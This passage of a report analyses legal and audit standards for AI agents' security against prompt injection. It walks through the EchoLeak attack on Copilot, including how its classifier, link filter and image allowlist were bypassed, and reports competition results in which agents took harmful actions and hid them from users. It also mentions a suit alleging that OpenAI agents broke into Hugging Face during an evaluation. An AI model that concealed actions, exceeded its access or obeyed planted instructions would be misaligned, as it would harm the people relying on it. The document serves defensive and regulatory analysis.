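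The FTC's case against the education company Illuminate also involved ignored warnings. *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the FTC closed the case on June 5, 2026, by approving a final order. Illuminate had stored students' data unencrypted until January 2022. According to Inside Privacy, an outside vendor had allegedly told the company of numerous weaknesses as early as 2020. The makers of AI models say openly that prompt injection is unsolved, so most owners of AI agents have had a comparable warning and can no longer plead ignorance.

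### The burden of proof in Europe

In an American negligence case, the victim normally has to prove that the security was inadequate. Where personal data are involved, EU data protection law puts the burden of proof on the organisation. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, to take measures that ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". The same duty applies to a *processor*, such as a software vendor handling data for the controller. Both may consider the state of the art and the cost of the measures. The article's examples of suitable measures include a process for regularly testing whether the security works.

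The leading ruling on this article is *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2023. *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements (2024)* describes it as the court's first judgment specifically about the GDPR's security requirements. In July 2019 it emerged that hackers had broken into Bulgaria's revenue agency and published data on more than six million people. One of those people, VB, sued the agency for 1,000 leva (about €510) over her fear that someone might misuse her data. A Sofia court dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was lacking. Bulgaria's supreme administrative court then asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the law.

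The court held that the breach did not by itself prove that the agency's measures were inappropriate, because the GDPR sets up a system for managing risk and "in no way purports to eliminate" breaches. By the same reasoning, a successful prompt injection would not by itself prove that an AI agent's security measures were inappropriate. But the agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate, since an outsider like VB could hardly know how a revenue agency protects its computers.

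A court has to judge an organisation's security measures in two stages. It first identifies the risks, with their likelihood and severity, and then decides whether the measures were appropriate to those risks. The organisation has some discretion in choosing its measures. The court must still examine their content, how the organisation applied them, and their practical effect, so a well-written policy that nobody followed would fail.

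The court also held that a judge need not always order an expert's report, for instance if an independent public authority has recently reviewed the measures, and must not treat a favourable report as conclusive. An attack by criminals does not automatically excuse the organisation. If its own failure to protect the data made the attack possible, it remains responsible unless it proves that the failure did not cause the damage.

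Suppose that an injected email makes the invoice agent send an attacker the home addresses and account numbers of 300 self-employed suppliers. These are personal data, so Article 32 applies. The company would have a respectable defence if it could show from records made before the attack that it had listed this risk, limited the agent to one supplier's records at a time, and tested that limit every month, and if it could also show that the attacker got through because of a previously unknown fault in the database. If it had the same limit but no record of testing it, it could lose even if the limit had usually worked.

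Reasonable security is not a defence to every legal complaint, however. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe agents they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. US lenders that refuse credit must give reasons that accurately describe the factors they considered. If an injected value in a document changes the outcome, the lender may send the applicant a false explanation and so break the rule, however good its security was. Guda and colleagues' system passed the model only the fields it needed from each document. They accept that an attacker could still hide something in a field, and conclude that the lender must be able to reconstruct every decision.

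### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a duty specific to AI, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address attacks on the training data (data poisoning), attacks on ready-made components used in training (model poisoning), inputs designed to make a model err (adversarial examples), attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

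It is hard to argue that Article 15 excludes prompt injection, even though its list does not name it. A CV with hidden instructions to approve the candidate is an input designed to make a model err, and its author is an outsider trying to alter the output. It is harder to say how much resistance is "appropriate". Like the GDPR, Article 15 ties the measures to the circumstances and the risks. A provider could therefore comply even if attackers sometimes fool its model, provided that the rest of the system keeps the consequences proportionate.

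These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. The recruitment system that reads CVs is in the first group, and the hospital's medication agent would probably be in the second. An agent that only handles suppliers' invoices is unlikely to be high-risk, so Article 15 will probably give its owner little guidance.

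### The hardest rule: no known exploitable vulnerabilities

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, when its main duties take effect, manufacturers must supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". That phrase does not mention cost, and every agent contains a model with a widely known weakness to prompt injection. If that weakness counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, the rule would prohibit the sale of any agent in the EU.

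The Act's definitions give this reading some support. A vulnerability is a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. It is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operational conditions. A language model's tendency to follow planted instructions is a susceptibility, and criminals have tried to use it on real agents. The definitions contain no exception for weaknesses that every competing product shares or that nobody can repair. Someone who wanted to keep unsafe agents off the market could also argue that the rule is meant to make manufacturers wait until they can make a product safe.

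The opposite reading starts with the sentence containing the rule, which says manufacturers must meet it "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". The requirement above it is for an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks. Other requirements in the same list, such as limiting the attack surface and reducing the impact of incidents, would have little point if products had no exploitable weaknesses. The definitions also refer to weaknesses of a *product* under practical conditions. If an agent's model can be fooled but the software around it blocks every harmful action, an adversary cannot effectively use the weakness. Finally, legislators are unlikely to have banned a whole class of software without mentioning it, given that a separate EU law permits high-risk AI on conditions.

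The second reading is better, but a manufacturer could abuse it by calling any awkward discovery a general limitation of language models and continuing to sell. A sensible rule would distinguish the general tendency of models to follow planted text from a demonstrated way to exploit a particular product. Suppose the vendor of an invoice agent learns that a certain email makes its product, as shipped, replace a supplier's account number in one attempt out of a hundred. Because the attack is repeatable and results in a diverted payment, it exploits a known exploitable vulnerability on any natural reading, and the vendor has to fix it before selling more copies. The vendor can do so without retraining the model, by having the product hold any payment to a new account until an employee has confirmed the account with the supplier.

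This line could discourage testing, since a vendor that never tests its product will know of fewer vulnerabilities. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this by requiring regular security tests. If a high-risk AI system falls under both this Act and the AI Act, a manufacturer that demonstrably meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15. A vendor therefore has good reason to decide early how to interpret the rule and to record its reasoning.

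One part of the Act has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A company that builds an agent only for its own use has no such duty, because it does not put a product on the market. Many services that run entirely in the cloud are also outside the Act.

### EchoLeak

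None of these rulings and settlements concerned prompt injection, so applying them to it takes some inference. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good test case because its details are public. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail and files. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs described how an outsider could steal data through Copilot with one email. The flaw is listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2025-32711.

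The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. When they later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search could pick up the attacker's email along with the company's own documents. The email contained instructions for the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, the request sent the information outside the company.

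Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier checked for injected instructions, but Aim got past it by wording the email as if to a human reader and never mentioning Copilot. A filter removed links to outside sites but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but those included some of Microsoft's own services, and Aim found one that would forward a request to any site the attacker chose.

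The general kind of attack was foreseeable. Researchers had described indirect prompt injection in early 2023, and others soon showed that chatbots could leak data through image URLs. In August 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Copilot itself that began with a planted message and ended with a link for the victim to click. Nobody had published the exact combination that Aim used, but the court in *Carroll Towing* did not require the barge's owner to foresee the exact way the barge was damaged, which was by a tanker's propeller.

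Precautions were also available. Copilot could have refused to load any image whose address the model had written, though its answers would have lost some pictures. Microsoft could have kept strangers' emails out of any prompt that also contained confidential files, but this would have limited Copilot more, because employees often want answers that draw on both. The first precaution looks like a small burden beside the possible loss of a company's most sensitive documents. Microsoft could reply that it had taken a weaker form of that precaution by approving only certain addresses, and that engineers miss things. A court might accept this. Microsoft's position would be weakest on the approved service that forwarded requests, since a deliberate check of the list should have found it, and that check doesn't involve a language model.

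Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim published, and said that no customers had been affected. A negligence claim requires a loss, so on the known facts nobody has a claim. The FTC's standard is wider because it includes practices that are *likely* to cause injury. In *LabMD*, the Commission and its administrative law judge disagreed about whether exposing data is enough to meet that standard when no one has misused the data, and the appeal court did not decide the question.

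If someone had stolen personal data this way, Microsoft's customers, as controllers under the GDPR, would have had to prove that their security was appropriate. They could show that they had restricted which files Copilot could search, but they could not inspect or repair Microsoft's filters. Most of their evidence would have had to come from Microsoft. A company that buys an agent should therefore specify in the contract what evidence the vendor will provide after an incident, because the two may be blaming each other by then.

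If the Cyber Resilience Act had applied, the vulnerability would have become "known" under the proposed line when Aim reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Until then, Microsoft knew only that attacks of this type were possible. After the report, compliance would have depended on how quickly Microsoft fixed it, since the Act requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities without delay.

American courts may soon clarify what safeguards they expect around AI agents. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The suit does not concern prompt injection, but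 if it reaches judgment, the court will have to decide which precautions a company should have taken around a model whose behaviour it could not guarantee, and the owner of a hijacked agent would face the same question.

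## What auditors mean by an effective control and reasonable assurance

A court usually examines an agent's security after somebody has suffered a loss, whereas an auditor examines it beforehand. The company under audit normally pays the auditor. Customers rely on the result because few of them can inspect a vendor's systems themselves. Suppose the company rents its invoice agent from a vendor, asks how the vendor deals with prompt injection, and receives an auditor's report. Even if the report is thorough and favourable, the company may learn very little from it about injection.

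### Two meanings of "reasonable"

Managers use "reasonable assurance" to describe what their controls provide, while auditors use it to describe their own confidence in a statement. Under the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), which the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) publishes for audits of service providers, a company's controls should give reasonable assurance that it will achieve its objectives. A control can meet this standard without being perfect. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance has collected enough evidence to be highly, though not absolutely, confident that the statement is right in every respect that matters to its readers.

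If a vendor states that its filter stops half of all injected emails, an auditor could test the filter carefully and give reasonable assurance that the statement is true, even though the filter is poor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI developers, points out that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. So when a vendor claims to have reasonable assurance against prompt injection, the customer should check the exact statement that the auditor signed.

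### Levels of assurance

ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results, defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the controls operated effectively. For limited assurance, the auditor does much less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests the statement being checked is wrong. American standards call a reasonable assurance engagement an examination and a limited assurance engagement a review. A SOC 2 report, which many software vendors give their customers, results from an examination, as Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* explains.

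A company might require an employee to phone a supplier before it changes that supplier's bank details. For limited assurance, an auditor might ask the head of accounts payable whether staff make the calls, and check that the number of calls looks plausible given the number of changes. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would pick particular changes, find the record of each call, and compare the phone number dialled with the one on file at the time.

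Neither standard attaches a percentage to either level, so nobody can compare an auditor's confidence with an attack success rate. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more detailed scale, AI Assurance Levels, that would show readers which errors an auditor could not rule out. That would be useful for prompt injection, where readers most need to know which attacks nobody tried.

### What the auditor measures against

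To judge the statement, an auditor needs suitable criteria, which the American standards require to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. "The agent is secure against prompt injection" is not measurable as written, because two competent auditors could study the same agent and disagree, like the two experts that the judges imagined in *LabMD*. A much better criterion is "No change of bank details takes effect until an employee has phoned the supplier on the number already on file", because an auditor can check it for every change. It is still incomplete if the agent can also propose payments for work that nobody did.

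The *Trust Services Criteria* are broader than either sentence. A criterion might require a company to restrict access to its systems, and the company chooses the controls. Each criterion comes with *points of focus*, which describe features a good set of controls may have. Management can adapt them or leave out those that don't fit. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every point, as long as they materially meet the criterion.

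This flexibility lets a payroll firm and a cloud host use the same criteria, but it makes favourable reports hard to compare. One vendor may have met the access criteria by strictly limiting what its agent can change, while another may have met them with passwords and staff training, without considering what an outsider could do through the agent. A customer can see the difference only by reading the list of controls.

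### Opinions and certificates

In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on management's description of a system and on the controls in it. The opinion may be *qualified*, meaning the accountant agrees except on a stated matter. A certificate is a much shorter document, in which a certification body confirms that an organisation's way of managing something conforms to a standard. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance visit each year, and customers seldom see the findings behind it.

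The invoice agent's vendor might hold any of four documents. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI, as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security.

| Document | What it establishes about the invoice agent | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | On one date, the vendor's listed controls existed and would meet the criteria if they worked as described | Whether anyone followed them on any other day |
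| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The listed controls also operated over a period, often six to twelve months, apart from any exceptions in the report | Attacks that the listed controls don't address, and how often the model obeys planted text |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The vendor has a working process for finding, treating and accepting security risks within a stated scope | Whether the remaining risk is small, and whether each control worked all year |
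| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor has a working process for governing its AI systems, including assessing their effects on people | Whether this particular agent resists injection |

A Type 1 report is evidence of *design effectiveness*, and a Type 2 report adds evidence of *operating effectiveness*. For the phone check, a Type 1 auditor could read the procedure, see the screen where staff record their calls, and conclude that the control is well designed. Only a Type 2 auditor would discover that staff stopped phoning during the busy weeks at the end of each quarter.

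Even a Type 2 report may omit the parts that matter most. If the vendor rents its model from another company, it can "carve out" that company, which means the report names the model provider but the auditor does not test its controls. The report also lists controls the customer is expected to operate. If phoning suppliers is on that list, the auditor has assumed that the customer does it. If the customer never reads the list, it may leave the calls to the vendor, and the suppliers will not be phoned.

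The vendor also chooses which categories a SOC 2 report covers, apart from security, which is compulsory. *Processing integrity*, an optional category, concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. It is the category closest to the harm that a hijacked invoice agent would do. Schellman, an audit firm, calls it very pertinent to AI systems but one of the rarest categories in SOC 2 examinations.

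A customer should first check the scope of an ISO certificate, because a vendor can certify the part of its business that runs its servers and leave out the team that builds the agent. Even if the agent is in scope, a vendor with lax criteria for accepting risk can conform to the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are also new, so auditors have had little time to agree on how deeply to examine an agent. The US accreditation body ANAB first accredited a certifier for that standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, another audit firm.

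### Prompt injection enters the draft criteria

In late October 2026, the AICPA published a draft of new criteria for SOC 2 reports. *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calls it the first substantive rewrite since 2017. The draft would cut the criteria from 61 to 50 and add points of focus on AI. According to one analysis Fitzgerald cites, 17 of the 50 mention AI, and prompt injection appears under CC5.6, one of the criteria on system access.

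The draft gives auditors a clear reason to ask about injection, but it does not require any particular defence. Companies do not have to satisfy every point of focus, and the AICPA is still developing guidance on how to apply the criteria to AI components. A vendor with an untested filter and a vendor that prevents its agent from changing bank details could both argue that they had addressed CC5.6. The auditor would have to decide whether the filter was enough.

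Two other proposals may matter more to owners of agents. A criterion on vendors would have companies evaluate outside components, including AI models and plugins, which would make it harder to carve out a model provider and then ignore it. The draft also expands the change-management criteria from one to three. An agent's behaviour can change whenever a provider updates the model, so an auditor could ask who tests the agent after each update.

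The AICPA is taking comments on its proposed SOC 2 criteria until January 15, 2027. The criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027, with early adoption allowed (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA is also revising its rules on how companies describe their systems in these reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). In October, it joined a specialist company in offering a certification for AI agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The underlying American standards for examinations and reviews are also under revision, and a draft was open for comment until June 30, 2026 (Journal of Accountancy, *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards*).

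A SOC 2 report that a vendor sends today is therefore almost certainly based on the 2017 criteria. The auditor may have considered prompt injection, but only if the vendor listed a control against it or the auditor thought to ask.

### A control that works as designed and still fails

Auditors developed their methods for controls that either operated or did not. For example, if the supplier database is set to reject any change of bank details without a confirmation code from an employee, an auditor can test the rule by trying a change without a code. Ordinary software will treat the next such change the same way, so one test may be enough if the auditor also checks who can alter the rule. If a change went through without a code at any time in the year, the control failed, and the auditor can look for the cause.

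The auditor tests a control that people carry out, such as the phone call, by checking a sample of cases. A missing call is an *exception*, a case in which the control did not operate as described. One exception does not automatically lead to a qualified opinion. The auditor asks why it happened, whether there were others, and whether the control still achieved its purpose.

Now suppose the vendor has a filter that reads every email and blocks those that seem to contain injected instructions. The logs show that the filter ran on all 200,000 emails. It blocked 198 of the 200 that carried an injection, and the other two got through even though nobody skipped a step and the software did not crash. An auditor would have to conclude that the control operated throughout, although it did not always work.

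An auditor probably would not find the two failures anyway. If the auditor picks 25 of the year's emails at random, the chance of picking at least one of the two is about

25 × 2 ÷ 200,000 = 1 in 4,000

The filter's own logs don't show which emails it wrongly let through, because those emails look the same in the log as legitimate ones. Repeating a single test is not conclusive either, since a model can refuse a planted instruction once and follow the same words the next time. The AICPA's October 2026 practice aid for auditors of financial statements covers how AI differs from standard automation and how this may affect an auditor's assessment of risk, according to Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*.

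Auditors could handle such a filter in three ways, and existing standards don't say which is right.

#### Count every failure as an exception

The auditor could treat each successful injection as an exception, like a missed phone call. This requires no new theory and stops a vendor from hiding a failure behind a good average. Someone should investigate each success, even if there are only two a year, because an email that works once may also work against other customers.

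However, like the EU rule on known vulnerabilities, it rewards vendors for not testing. It also leaves the auditor with nothing sensible to recommend. A manager can retrain an employee who forgets to phone, or can redesign the form. But if a model follows one planted instruction in a hundred, the vendor may be able to block that email and still cannot promise that no other will work. If every honest report contains such exceptions, readers will learn to ignore them, including the ones that reveal a serious flaw.

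#### Write the failure rate into the control

The vendor could instead describe its control as a filter that blocks at least 98 per cent of the attacks in a monthly test. The auditor would check that the vendor ran the test each month, that the results were genuine, and that the vendor acted whenever the rate fell below 98 per cent. Two failures in 200 attacks would then be consistent with the control's design, but a skipped test would be an exception.

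Engineers already accept this for other equipment. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, grades a safety function by its probability of failing when needed. At the second of its four levels, a rarely used function such as an emergency shutdown may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. The finance director also needs a stated failure rate to estimate the yearly loss.

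Unlike an emergency valve, the filter faces an opponent who studies its failures. A rate of 98 per cent describes its performance against one set of attacks, and an attacker can use others. The vendor usually chooses both the test set and the target. If it wrote "at least 50 per cent" into the description, a filter that missed half of all attacks would operate as designed. The auditor would therefore have to judge whether the test was hard enough and the target high enough, and the current criteria contain no guidance on either. How far a test result applies to a particular deployment also depends on how many attempts the testers made and how they chose them.

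An accountant can avoid that judgement by agreeing to carry out a fixed list of tests and report the results without giving an opinion. The American standards call this an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* offers one for AI systems, on the grounds that SOC reports are not built to validate accuracy. Sensiba has an interest in saying so because it sells the service, but it is right about SOC reports. The customer would learn that the filter blocked 196 of 200 attacks on a stated list, and would have to decide for itself whether that was good enough.

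#### Rely only on the controls around the model

The auditor could also assume that an attacker can make the model output anything, and test only the software and people that could stop that output from causing harm. Linford & Co, an audit firm, took roughly this position in April 2026. The website State of AI quotes the firm as saying that auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around an AI system but not on the system's output.

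This position fits David C's advice to judge an agent by the worst an attacker could do with its tools. It also lets auditors use methods they already know, and a finding about the database still holds after the model is updated. It is clearly the best of the three positions for controls such as a payment limit or a rule that blocks changes made without a code.

It becomes expensive when the surrounding control is itself imperfect. In the earlier example, 200 injected emails a year each threatened a £20,000 invoice, the phone check stopped 19 frauds in 20, and the company tolerated a loss of £40,000 a year. If the auditor gives the model no credit at all, every attack reaches the phone check, and the expected loss is

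200 × £20,000 × 0.05 = £200,000 a year

That is five times what the company tolerates. To meet its limit without relying on the model, the company would need a check that stops 99 frauds in 100. An employee who phones the supplier can also carry out the check correctly and still miss a fraud, because a criminal may have taken over the supplier's line. An audit that leaves out the model may therefore still have to account for failure rates.

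Some agents have no useful controls around the model. If an injection makes the summariser of public web pages describe a fraudulent investment as safe, the harm is in the text, and no payment limit or access rule will prevent it. The auditor could confirm that the summariser had no access to private data, but could not determine whether its summaries were trustworthy.

#### What to do about the invoice agent

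The auditor could use this arithmetic to combine the three. With the phone check in place, the company can tolerate an attack success rate of up to 20 per cent. It therefore needs evidence only that the model resists 80 per cent of attacks, not the 99 per cent the vendor claims. This weaker claim could remain true even if attackers improved considerably. The auditor could test the phone check fully, rely on the model only for the weaker claim, and treat a skipped test or a result below 80 per cent as an exception. The vendor should still investigate each successful attack, because a repeatable one could soon push the success rate above 20 per cent.

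This does not work where even one successful injection is intolerable, as with the hospital agent that changes medication orders. An auditor there should not rely on the model to resist injection, and should concentrate on whether a doctor or pharmacist really examines each order.

### Whether the auditor knows enough

All three approaches need an auditor who can tell a serious test from a weak one. Accountants know how to examine controls and evidence, but few have tried to hijack an agent. *The trust problem with AI*, from British Columbia's professional body for accountants (CPABC), argues that their experience of assessing systems against criteria is a solid foundation, but that it would be naïve to expect them to provide AI assurance alone. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists the audit team's competence among the issues that AI raises for SOC examinations.

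Auditing standards let a firm bring in specialists, but the firm remains responsible for the opinion and must know enough to judge their work. A customer can learn more by asking who designed the injection tests than by asking which standard the auditor followed. If the vendor supplied the tests, the auditor has mostly confirmed that the vendor can pass its own tests.

### Whether the auditor is independent enough

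Professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no matter that depends on money and personal relationships. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this is too crude for agents, especially now that auditors use agents themselves. They propose three grades from 0 to 3:

- **Who controls the auditor.** An agent that reviews itself gets 0, and an internal audit team in the same reporting line gets 1. An outside firm that the company pays gets 2. A grade of 3 requires someone else, such as a regulator or insurer, to appoint and pay the auditor.
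- **What technology the two share.** An auditing agent that runs on the same model and tools as the agent under audit gets 0. A different version of the model gets 1, and a different vendor's model and tools get 2. For 3, the two must share no trained component. If either side won't disclose what it uses, the grade cannot exceed 1.
- **Who could have altered the evidence.** The agent's own account gets 0, and ordinary logs under the provider's control get 1. Signed logs that an outside party has witnessed get 2, because later tampering would show. For 3, protected hardware must also prevent the provider from inventing the records in the first place.

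An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An ordinary SOC 2 examination by human accountants would get 2 for control, because the vendor pays the accountants. If they relied on the vendor's own logs, the examination would get 1 for evidence and therefore 1 overall.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scale to an agent much like the invoice agent. Their agent matches invoices to orders and deliveries and flags any that don't agree. An attacker puts an instruction in a supplier's note that makes the agent suppress a flag. The company's internal audit team checks the work with a second agent from the same model family, which reads the same note and is likely to fail in the same way.

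They put numbers on this with a model of shared failures borrowed from reliability engineering. They assume that the first agent misses 10 per cent of faults, that 90 per cent of those misses have a cause that also affects the second agent, and that the internal team reports 60 per cent of what the second agent finds. The second agent then catches only 9.9 per cent of what the first one missed, and the share that it catches and the team reports is

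0.099 × 0.6 = 5.9 per cent

With an outside firm, a different vendor's model, a fixed rule engine and tamper-evident records, the figure for the injected note rises to 77.3 per cent. Both figures are calculated from assumptions, not measured. Reasonable changes to those assumptions move the first figure between 2.0 and 15.7 per cent, and a less generous assumption about the rule engine's contribution cuts the second to 45.8 per cent. The gap between the two arrangements remains in every version tested.

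Adding more agents of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, then *n* auditors are worth

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand agents are worth fewer than two. There is some evidence that real correlations are about this high. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, provided roughly two independent votes. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, although the models in that study were judging text and not auditing.

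The weakest part of the proposal is the single overall grade. In the proposal's own calculations, an internal team with a different model and excellent records catches 51.6 per cent of the injected notes, while an outside arrangement that meets the suggested minimum for high-risk systems catches 45.8 per cent, yet the internal team gets the lower grade. The proposal describes its thresholds as placeholders until someone measures real audits. The three separate grades are more useful than the total because a customer can use them to decide what to ask next. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, addresses only the auditor's impartiality, so a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not necessarily cover the questions about shared technology and evidence.

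Evidence can earn a high grade and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider of verification tools that observed 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because its readings may have been partial. In 74 of the 82, the software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Such a record can be signed, witnessed and genuine but cover only the beginning of a document. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the reading finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. If the vendor's logging software cuts off long emails, an attacker's instruction at the bottom of one will be missing from the log even if nobody has tampered with it.

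## Measured attack success rates

An attack success rate depends on the test as much as on the model. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic published rates ranging from 0 to 91 per cent for one of its models, Claude Opus 5. The tests differed in the number of attempts, how well the attacker had prepared, and which safeguards were running. If a vendor says its invoice agent resists 99 per cent of attacks, the customer needs to know what kind of test produced that figure.

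### How an injection test works

To test the invoice agent, the company would first build a *scenario*. It would connect a copy of the agent to a fake inbox and a fake supplier database, and give the agent an ordinary task, such as processing the morning's invoices. One email would have a gap for the attacker's text. The attacker also needs a goal that software can check, such as "replace supplier 114's account number" rather than the vaguer "make the agent misbehave". A program can check the first goal by comparing the database before and after the test.

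The company then chooses between a fixed list of attacks and an adaptive test. A fixed list contains attacks that worked on earlier models, and it is cheaper and easy to repeat every month. In an adaptive test, people or specially trained software try an attack, look at what the agent did and improve the next attempt. The company must also decide how many attempts to allow, and whether to test the model alone or with the filters and approval rules it will have in use.

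Success rates can also be measured per attempt or per scenario. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each. The success rate is 1 per cent per attempt and 100 per cent per scenario. An estimate of yearly loss uses the per-attempt rate, but the per-scenario rate matters more if one success would be a disaster and the attacker can keep trying.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

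Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK's AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) also collaborated. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

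Of the 41 scenarios, 18 used agents that call tools, 15 used agents that write code, and 8 used agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox and must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its reply.

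Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with an attack success rate of 0.5 per cent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least resistant, with 8.5 per cent. The rates are much higher when counted by scenario. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Counting an attack as successful only if the agent also concealed it lowered the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but hid it well enough to count in only about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts and hid it in about a quarter of those. The rate for concealed attacks is a reasonable measure for an assistant whose user reads every reply. Nobody reads the invoice agent's account of every email, so the rate for all harmful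 actions is more relevant to its owner.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging, and they submitted about 68,000 attempts. Across all models, 3.2 per cent of attempts and 12.8 per cent of submissions succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues used the rate per attempt, which suits an attacker who has to send every trial to the real target. An attacker who can rehearse elsewhere and send only his best email would have a higher success rate.

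Participants had some advantages over real attackers because they saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn of conversation. This is right about the information attackers have, but the rates average over participants of very different skill, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker working patiently on a single agent could exceed the average rate. For every model, successes also kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

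More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a test of graduate-level science was weak and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on the test, but attackers succeeded in 8.5 per cent of attempts against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. A model's family and training seemed to matter more than its capability.

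#### Attacks that worked on several models

Gray Swan also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded most often on the other models. The 44 in the sample had success rates of 44 to 81 per cent, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attack texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

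These results support the earlier concern that a single attack could reach many companies at once. Using models from different vendors gives some protection against an attacker who has only beaten a weak model, but much less against one who has beaten the strongest. However, attacks often failed to transfer to other models, and many failed even when Gray Swan repeated them on the model where they had first succeeded. An insurer should therefore assume that losses from injection are correlated, but not perfectly.

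### Why fixed test sets lost credit

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack suited to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Until recently, researchers commonly tested a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, and these results show that such tests can be misleading.

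In most of these attacks, a program proposed several versions of an attack, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to write the next batch. The team ran this loop in several ways, including with a language model that it trained by reinforcement learning and with a search that repeatedly rewrote promising attacks. It also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

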